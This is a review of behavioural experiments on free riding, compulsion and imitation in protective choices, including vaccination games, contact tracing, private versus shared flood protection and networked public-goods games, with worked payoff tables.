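None of the three games settled on a predicted equilibrium. One pair experimented throughout. The other pair moved to high protection but kept buying a good deal of recovery, even though few attacks succeeded after round 50. In the group of three, two players came close to relying on recovery alone, and the third never adapted to them. Seven people are too few to show how common these behaviours are, but the second pair's choices suggest that people may buy a private remedy on top of shared protection.

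Gross and De Dreu (2019), in *Individual solutions to shared problems create a modern tragedy of the commons*, gave a similar choice to 160 people in groups of four. The game resembled a village facing a flood, where residents can build one dam together or each build their own. Each player had 100 points to spend over ten rounds. A shared solution cost the group 160 points, or 40 each. A private one cost between 40 and 80 and protected only its buyer. Players with neither solution lost all their remaining points.

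When a private solution cost 80 points, 80% of players solved the problem together, and 26% were free riders, who gave fewer than 40 points and did not try to solve the problem privately. When it cost 40, 99% solved the problem privately, which left almost nobody to free ride. At prices in between, groups wasted points. On average, groups turned to the shared solution only when the private one cost more than 1.7 times as much as an equal share of the shared one.

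Former free riders were no more likely than other players to switch to the private solution as it became cheaper. People who choose a private solution may therefore be avoiding dependence on others rather than simply looking for another way to contribute less. In *Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality*, Gross, Veistola and colleagues (2020) distinguish between abstaining from a shared solution out of greed, in the hope of benefiting from others' contributions, and abstaining out of fear that others will exploit one's own. Only fear can lead someone to pay for a private solution, because a person who is already safe gains nothing from the shared one.

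In a version of their experiment with no private solution, 78% of groups reached the shared one. When a private solution cost no more than an equal share of the shared one and all members had the same resources, no group reached the shared solution and 93% of members saved themselves. In other groups, two members had 120 units and two had 60. The richer members often contributed nothing to the shared solution, and the poorer ones, who depended on it more, were the most at risk of losing everything.

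In these games, a private solution protects its buyer completely and a shared one works only if the group raises enough money, so the games do not model contagion. But they do suggest that if computer owners can make backups, some of those without antivirus software are not relying on anyone else.

### Removing the option to abstain

Making everyone buy protection ends free riding, but it does not always help the group. It would leave the two airlines in the prisoner's dilemma better off. In the three-agent example, however, it costs more than the equilibrium with two free riders.

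No published network experiment appears to have removed the option to abstain. Gallo and colleagues' distancing experiment only made abstaining more expensive, through a 15-point fine. *Experience of the COVID-19 pandemic in Wuhan leads to a lasting increase in social distancing* (2022) used the same fine.

*The economic and health impacts of contact tracing and quarantine programs* (Barak, Gallo and Langtry, 2022) is the closest test. The researchers recruited 731 US adults online and put them in groups of 12 to 15 who mixed at random instead of along fixed links. In each round, players earned up to 100 points from economic activity, which also spread infection, and lost 150 points if infected. They could join a free tracing scheme that alerted a third of its exposed members, who could then quarantine for a round, earning nothing from activity while they did.

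Quarantine protected only other people, since anyone who received an alert was already certain to fall ill. A selfish player would therefore refuse it whatever the others did. When both tracing and quarantine were optional, 80% of players joined the scheme and 52% of those alerted went into quarantine. Alerted players who did not quarantine became more active, apparently because they knew they could not catch the disease again in that round.

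Making both joining the tracing scheme and quarantining compulsory lowered a player's chance of infection by about 6 percentage points at first, and by more in later rounds, without reducing average activity among players outside quarantine. Making only quarantine compulsory did not improve on the voluntary system. It cut membership of the scheme by about 14 percentage points, because joining now meant agreeing to quarantine.

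Barak and colleagues also found signs of free riding between political groups. Conservative players were more active than liberal players and joined the scheme less often (62% of the time, compared with 77%), yet earned about 6 points more per round. In simulations of all-conservative and all-liberal groups, the conservative groups did worse under every system except full compulsion, where the two did about equally well. This suggests that conservatives in the mixed groups had benefited from liberals' caution.

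Compulsion can also affect decisions that remain voluntary. Cornelia Betsch and Robert Böhm tested this in an online vaccination game with 297 people, reported in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's digest of *The European Journal of Public Health* (2016). The first of two vaccinations was compulsory for 144 participants and voluntary for the other 153, while the second was voluntary for everyone. Compulsion angered participants with a rather negative attitude to vaccination and reduced their uptake of the second vaccine by 39%. Their anger suggests that they abstained out of resentment rather than to free ride.

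*Vaccination policy reactance* (Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues, 2021) found that anger at a COVID-19 vaccine mandate could make people less willing to have a flu vaccine or take other precautions, based on 4,629 participants in Germany and the United States. *Rather than inducing psychological reactance, requiring vaccination strengthens intentions to vaccinate* found that requiring a COVID-19 vaccine for work, school or travel made Americans more willing to have it, including those most inclined to resist pressure. The two findings are compatible, because a requirement may increase uptake of the vaccine it covers while reducing other kinds of protection. However, both survey experiments measured intentions, not what people went on to do.

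People may also accept compulsion more readily when they see what happens without it. In *Individual Preferences for Voluntary vs. Mandatory Vaccination Policies*, Meier, Böhm and colleagues (2019) had 168 people choose between a voluntary and a mandatory policy in each round of a vaccination game. Under the voluntary policy, support for a mandate rose as vaccination rates fell and the risk of infection grew. Under the mandate, people who suffered side effects became keener on the voluntary policy, especially if they already disliked vaccination. As participants gained experience of both policies, their preference for the voluntary one increased.

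## How people respond when they see that others are protected

When vaccination rates fell in Meier and colleagues' game, players became keener on a mandate, but they could also have responded by getting vaccinated. How people respond to others' protection directly tests for free riding, because free riders buy less protection after seeing that others have bought it. People who follow norms (shared ideas of what people usually do or ought to do) and conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do, should buy more.

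### Telling the motives apart

| Reason for buying | Likely response when more people are protected | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| To lower one's own risk | Buy less | There is less contagion left to stop |
| To protect other people | Buy less | Fewer people still need protecting |
| To follow a norm or return a favour | Buy more | Buying seems more normal, or fairer |
| To be safe when the danger is unclear | Buy more | Others' purchases suggest that the danger is real |

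The first row assumes total protection. With direct-risk protection, even a selfish person should buy more.

A fall in purchases does not prove free riding, because people who buy to benefit others can also have less reason to buy as coverage rises. In the group of three linked agents, for example, each further purchase benefits the others less than the last.

If people buy when their neighbours do, that does not prove imitation either. *Bandwagoning, free‐riding and heterogeneity in influenza vaccine decisions* (Galizzi, Lau and colleagues, 2022) describes several surveys in which people who thought that others vaccinated were more likely to have done so themselves. But a local outbreak or a campaign at work could have persuaded everyone at once, and vaccinated people may assume that others are like them. To rule out these explanations, researchers need to control what participants learn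 about others, preferably by assigning it at random.

Researchers also need to separate the effect of the norm from the effect of the risk, because high coverage makes vaccination look normal and infection less likely. Korn (2019), in *Vaccination as social interaction*, reports two experiments that together come close to doing this. In the first, 288 people played a vaccination game for 20 rounds in groups of twelve. Some learned how many people had vaccinated in another group, which could not infect them. This information could convey a norm but not a change in risk, and it had no significant effect.

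In the second experiment, 96 people played the game and then imagined that another group was about to join theirs. Participants were less willing to vaccinate when the newcomers had a better vaccination record, especially in groups that had previously vaccinated more. Participants thus responded to others' coverage when it affected their own risk, as free riding predicts. But the newcomers were imaginary, and the groups in the first experiment were distinguished only by colour, so participants may have felt no pressure to copy the other group.

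*Effect of local versus global risk and normative information on voluntary quarantine* is the protocol for a planned trial that uses a smartphone game in which a virtual disease spreads between participants. The researchers will test how information about risk and norms affects quarantine, and whether it matters if the information is local or global.

### Responses when players know the risk

Ibuka and colleagues ran their vaccination game with 269 students at Rutgers University, in 29 groups of eight to ten. Each group played 24 rounds. Players started with 2,000 points, worth up to ten dollars at the end, and paid 20 or 60 points whenever they vaccinated. After each round they learned how many others had vaccinated and how many people had been infected. Immunity did not carry over to the next round.

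Vaccination halved both a player's chance of infection and the points lost if infected. An unvaccinated "young" player lost 100 points when infected, while an unvaccinated "elderly" player lost 150 if the flu was mild and 400 if it was severe. Players saw a table of infection risks at each level of vaccination coverage, for a high-risk and a low-risk version of the disease.

These figures determine what vaccination was worth to a selfish, risk-neutral player. Suppose six of the other nine players in a group vaccinate in the high-risk version. A young player who stays unvaccinated then has a 70% chance of losing 100 points, an expected loss of 70. If that player vaccinates too, coverage rises to 70% and the player has a 5% chance of losing 50 points, an expected loss of 2.5. Vaccination is therefore worth 67.5 points.

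| Version | Others vaccinated, out of nine | Risk if unvaccinated | Risk if vaccinated | Value to a young player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 0 | 100% | 50% | 75 |
| High risk | 5 | 80% | 35% | 62.5 |
| High risk | 6 | 70% | 5% | 67.5 |
| High risk | 7 | 10% | 3% | 8.5 |
| Low risk | 0 | 80% | 35% | 62.5 |
| Low risk | 1 | 70% | 5% | 67.5 |
| Low risk | 2 | 10% | 3% | 8.5 |

A young player should therefore vaccinate at either price if no more than six others do in the high-risk version, or no more than one in the low-risk version. If more do, the vaccine is not worth even 20 points. The same rule holds for elderly players, except that the limit is one person higher when the flu is severe and the vaccine is cheap.

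In the selfish equilibrium, seven players out of ten vaccinate in the high-risk version. In the low-risk version, two do, or three if the flu is severe, the vaccine is cheap and there are enough elderly players. Actual coverage was 67% in the high-risk version, close to the predicted 70%, and 40% in the low-risk version, well above the predicted 20% or 30%. Overall, players vaccinated in 53% of their decisions.

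Individual players responded to others' choices much less sharply than the best response would require. Ibuka and colleagues estimate that the probability of vaccinating fell by 19 percentage points as the share of others who had vaccinated in the previous round rose from none to all, or about 2 points for each additional vaccinated person in a group of ten.

| Version | Probability of vaccinating after nobody else had | After everyone else had | Selfish best response if others repeat their choices |
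|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 83% | 57% | From 100% to 0% |
| Low risk | 42% | 29% | From 100% to 0% |

Players vaccinated less when more of the others had vaccinated, as free riding predicts, and this response was stronger in the high-risk version. But many players vaccinated when they could expect almost no benefit, and many in the low-risk version abstained when nobody else had vaccinated, even though vaccination would then have been worth more than its price.

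The comparison with the best response is somewhat unfair to the players. They all chose at the same time, so the previous round was only a guide to what others would do. The prices and risks also changed every three rounds, so 7 of the 23 rounds in the analysis followed a round played under different conditions. If everyone abstained after seeing high coverage, coverage would collapse, so a player who foresaw this should vaccinate. Perfectly selfish players could also settle into an equilibrium where the same seven people vaccinate every round and nobody responds to the previous round's coverage.

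The groups also stayed together, so some players may have vaccinated because others had. The 19-point fall is a net effect, and if this conditional cooperation partly offset free riding, free riding alone may have caused a larger fall.

Players also responded to price and past infections, which hardly affected the selfish equilibrium. They vaccinated in 58% of decisions at the low price and 49% at the high one, although the predicted number of vaccinations was almost the same. Each past infection raised a player's probability of vaccinating by about 7 points, which is surprising because players knew the risks and an infection in one round had no effect on the next. Once Ibuka and colleagues accounted for infections, the effect of others' coverage was 16 points, so two or three infections were enough to offset it.

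### Did players understand whom they were protecting?

A player who ignores the benefit to others may be selfish or may not have noticed the benefit. Gretchen Chapman and colleagues tested these explanations in *Using Game Theory to Examine Incentives in Influenza Vaccination Behavior* (2012). In their game, young players spread the disease more than elderly players did, so vaccinating the young contributed more to herd immunity, but the elderly had more to lose from infection.

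When the researchers paid players for their own points, more elderly than young players vaccinated, as the selfish equilibrium predicts. When they paid players according to the group's total, more young than elderly players vaccinated, and the groups earned more. The young players could evidently work out that their vaccinations were especially useful, so confusion alone is unlikely to explain their lower uptake under individual payment. Their higher uptake under group payment does not show altruism, however, because that payment gave each of them a share of the benefit to others.

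Böhm, Betsch and Korn (2016), in *Selfish-rational non-vaccination*, introduced the I-Vax game, in which vaccination can have side effects and each person's risk of disease depends on how many others vaccinate. They found that players responded strategically. According to Galizzi and colleagues' account of the experiment, players were on average less likely to vaccinate as the share of others who vaccinated rose. Those who cared more about others vaccinated more, just as prosocial participants in Gallo and colleagues' experiment distanced more.

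Böhm and colleagues also found that losses from side effects influenced players more than losses from disease. This is omission bias, a tendency to mind harm caused by acting more than harm caused by failing to act. The bias could make free riding look more common than it is. If players treat a vaccine that costs 20 points as though it cost 30, they will abstain at a lower level of coverage than the purchase rule implies, and some who seem to be free riding may mainly be avoiding side effects.

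Responses also vary between people in ways that averages do not show. *Digital Gamification to Enhance Vaccine Knowledge and Uptake*, a review of vaccination games, describes a laboratory experiment with I-Vax in which people with a positive attitude to vaccination vaccinated more often and did not change their behaviour, while people with a neutral attitude switched more. Learning that others are protected may therefore mainly influence people without a settled view.

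### A disease that spreads between phones

In *Using smartphones to study vaccination decisions in the wild*, Girardini, Stopczynski and colleagues (2024) moved the I-Vax game out of the laboratory. The 494 participants, all first-year students at the Technical University of Denmark, carried smartphones provided by the researchers. A fictional disease could spread by Bluetooth between phones within about ten metres of each other. The students played 12 one-week rounds and could vaccinate at any time through an app.

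Players began each round with 100 points. Vaccination took 10 points and carried a 30% chance of side effects, which took another 30 on average, so vaccinated players lost an average of 19 points. The vaccine gave complete protection after about eight hours. Infection took 50 points on average. For a player trying to maximise their expected score, vaccination was therefore worthwhile if the chance of infection was above 38%.

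In rounds 1–4, players learned only their own results. In rounds 5–8, they also learned what share of their recent contacts was vaccinated, infected or still able to catch the disease. In rounds 9–12, they saw these figures for all players instead.

The table shows how several factors changed the odds of vaccinating, which are the probability of vaccinating divided by the probability of not vaccinating. An odds ratio above 1 means vaccination became more likely.

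| Factor | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| An infection that cost points in the previous round, for players who had not vaccinated | 6.70 | 4.91 to 9.15 |
| Figures for contacts, compared with own results only | 0.80 | 0.62 to 1.02 |
| Figures for the whole population, compared with own results only | 0.64 | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| Share of contacts vaccinated, from none to all | 0.92 | 0.27 to 3.17 |

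Players who had suffered losses from abstaining were much more likely to vaccinate. The odds ratio of 6.70 would raise a 20% chance of vaccinating to about 63%. Players who had vaccinated in the previous round were also much more likely to do so again, whether or not they had suffered side effects. This does not fit the omission bias that Böhm and colleagues found, because losses from abstaining changed behaviour here and losses from vaccinating did not.

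In the smartphone study, the share of contacts who had vaccinated had no detectable effect on the odds of vaccinating, but the interval is too wide to rule out a large one. The results are compatible with free riding as strong as in Ibuka and colleagues' Rutgers game, where the estimate corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.40, and also with imitation strong enough to triple the odds. The estimate for coverage in the whole population was even less precise.

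Players vaccinated less when they received population-wide figures, but free riding may not be the reason. These figures always came in the last four rounds, when students may have been losing interest. The analysis allowed for a steady decline over the semester, but not for a sharper drop towards the end. Players who were free riding on the population's coverage would also be expected to vaccinate less when that coverage was higher, and Girardini and colleagues could not detect this.

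The daily figures are weak evidence that players did respond to others. About 84% of vaccinations were on the first day of a round, before players had seen any figures for that week. Those who waited were more likely to vaccinate when they saw that more people were susceptible, and the increase was steeper for population-wide figures. Free riders would behave like this because their own risk is higher when others are unprotected, but people who wanted to protect the group would too.

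Other features of the game make its results harder to interpret. In some rounds the disease died out by chance, which may have taught players that abstaining was safe. The researchers gave iPads and fitness trackers to the players with the most points, so a player might gamble on avoiding both infection and the cost of the vaccine, even if vaccinating earned more on average. Girardini and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and treat all its findings as exploratory.

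### Imagining that others are vaccinated

In a 2018 online experiment, Galizzi and colleagues asked 1,365 UK adults about the flu vaccine and randomly assigned the information they received about others. Some saw no message about coverage. The rest had to imagine that a given percentage, from 10% to 95%, of the people they spent most time with outside their household normally had the vaccine.

Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to get vaccinated, and could also open a map of nearby pharmacies offering the vaccine. Those who saw no message gave an average rating of 41. The table shows how the other groups differed from this group, without adjusting for personal characteristics.

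| Coverage in the message | Stated likelihood of vaccinating | Probability of opening the map |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +1 | +12 points |
| 25% | +1 | +13 points |
| 50% | +3 | +10 points |
| 65% | +7 | +15 points |
| 75% | +12 | +17 points |
| 85% | +10 | +17 points |
| 95% | +9 | +10 points |

Higher vaccination coverage made people more willing to vaccinate, at least up to 75%. Galizzi and colleagues call this bandwagoning. The effect stopped growing at higher levels of coverage, where they suggest that free riding partly offset it.

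The evidence for imitation is stronger than the evidence for free riding. The estimates for stated likelihood have margins of error of about 7 points, so the small decline above 75% could easily be due to chance. The effect might also level off because people open to persuasion have already been persuaded. When Galizzi and colleagues adjusted for the gap between the message and what participants already believed, the stated likelihood kept rising up to 95%.

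The map results raise a different doubt. Even people who imagined 10% coverage were 12 percentage points more likely to open the map than those who saw no message, although such low coverage hardly suggests that vaccination is normal. The low figure may have alarmed them, or any message about vaccination may have interested them. Comparing the messages with one another avoids this problem, but the effect of coverage on map use is then much smaller.

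Nobody in this experiment paid for a vaccine or risked an infection, and participants knew that the coverage was imaginary. On average, they believed that about 38% of the people around them were vaccinated. Someone told to imagine 95% coverage may have wanted to follow the norm without feeling any safer, which would favour imitation over free riding.

### Conditional cooperation among neighbours

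People also imitate each other when real money is at stake. In *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments*, Suri and Watts (2010) put people in online networks of 24 players, each with five neighbours. In each of ten rounds, players received 10 points and chose how many to contribute. Each point contributed earned 0.4 points for the contributor and 0.4 for each neighbour.

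A player's immediate return from contributing was the same whatever the neighbours did, so a selfish player would never contribute. This rules out free riding in the sense used here, where neighbours' contributions make a player's own less valuable. Players who responded to their neighbours must therefore have had another reason, such as reciprocity, norms or the hope of encouraging future contributions.

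To measure that response, Suri and Watts replaced four players in each network with computer-controlled ones that always gave either everything or nothing, without telling the participants. Nearly every participant had exactly one of these as a neighbour. People contributed more than they did in networks without computer players if that neighbour gave everything, and less if it gave nothing.

Conditional cooperation can spread refusals as well as contributions, so it does not necessarily raise contributions overall. Suri and Watts compared five networks, ranging from separate groups whose members were all linked to one another to networks with random links. Average contributions did not differ significantly between the networks, although people might be expected to sustain cooperation better when their neighbours are also linked to one another. Links between neighbours made their contributions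 more similar, whether high or low.

Imitation also had a limit. In further games, Suri and Watts placed the fully contributing computer players next to each other, so some people had two as neighbours. These people gave more than those who had none, but less than people in the earlier games who had one. Suri and Watts suggest that too many generous neighbours tempt people to free ride. Since the return on a contribution had not changed, these people may instead have felt that the group was already doing well enough without them. People with one such neighbour and people with two played in separate sets of games, so other differences between the sets could also have played a part.

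The computer players influenced only their direct neighbours. People two links away gave slightly less than people in the same positions in networks with no computer players. So a campaign that relied on people copying their neighbours would do better to spread out its first volunteers than to concentrate them in one place.

### When imitation outweighs free riding

The experiments differ in how much others' choices reduced the benefit of acting oneself. A table showed Ibuka and colleagues' players that their risk would fall sharply once enough others had vaccinated, and they vaccinated less as coverage rose. Suri and Watts's players gained the same return from contributing whatever their neighbours did, and they tended to imitate them. Galizzi and colleagues gave participants no figures for the risk, so some may have taken others' vaccinations as a sign that flu was worth avoiding.

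This suggests that imitation is more likely to outweigh free riding when others' purchases do little to reduce a person's own risk, or when people do not know what the risk is. The comparison does not establish this, because the studies also differed in what participants were deciding and whether money depended on it.

In Galizzi and colleagues' model, both motives can operate in the same person. Vaccination has a health benefit, equal to the risk of infection multiplied by the harm infection would cause, and a norm benefit, which is the satisfaction of doing what others do. As coverage rises, the health benefit falls and the norm benefit grows, so a person becomes more or less willing to vaccinate depending on which changes faster.

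They conclude that imitation should prevail at low coverage and free riding at high coverage. This makes sense if the risk of infection falls slowly at first and then steeply as coverage rises. They describe the risk this way, but the condition in their formula implies the opposite. In Bauch and Earn's model of voluntary vaccination, the risk does fall slowly and then steeply.

Suppose that one infected person would infect five others if nobody were immune, that infection causes a loss of 100, and that each percentage point of coverage adds 0.5 to the norm benefit. Bauch and Earn's formula for the risk then gives these values.

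| Coverage | Risk if unvaccinated | Health benefit | Norm benefit | Total value of vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 40% | 67% | 67 | 20 | 87 |
| 60% | 50% | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| 70% | 33% | 33 | 35 | 68 |
| 80% | 0% | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Up to about 37% coverage, each new vaccination makes other people more willing to vaccinate. Between 37% and 80%, it makes them less willing, because the risk of infection is falling fast. Above 80%, the disease can no longer spread, so vaccinating has no remaining health benefit and further vaccinations only strengthen the social norm of vaccinating.

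If vaccination costs 45, purely self-interested people would stop vaccinating at 64% coverage. With the norm, coverage can settle at about 79%, or everyone can vaccinate. Universal vaccination is an equilibrium because the norm alone is then worth 50 to each person. A strong enough norm can therefore sustain voluntary eradication, which self-interest alone cannot do in Bauch and Earn's model. But the norm benefit exceeds the cost only above 90% coverage, and universal vaccination would stop being an equilibrium if the norm benefit fell by more than a tenth.

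Telling people about herd immunity could also either encourage or discourage vaccination, since they learn both that they can protect others and that others can protect them. In a meta-analysis of 43 studies with 101,720 participants, Böhm, Betsch and colleagues (2026, in *Health Games*) found that explaining that vaccination protects the community raised willingness to vaccinate for others' sake by 0.12 standard deviations on average, a small effect. Interactive simulations and other methods that let people experience the spread of disease had a larger effect, of 0.29.

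People may also enforce a norm by treating those who break it less well. Korn describes three online experiments in which 1,032 people played the vaccination game once and then decided how to divide money with others. Those who had vaccinated became less generous towards people who had not, even within their own group. Unvaccinated participants reacted in the same way, but less strongly. People who abstain may therefore lose some goodwill if their neighbours can see who is protected. A published coverage rate cannot have this effect, because it does not identify the abstainers.
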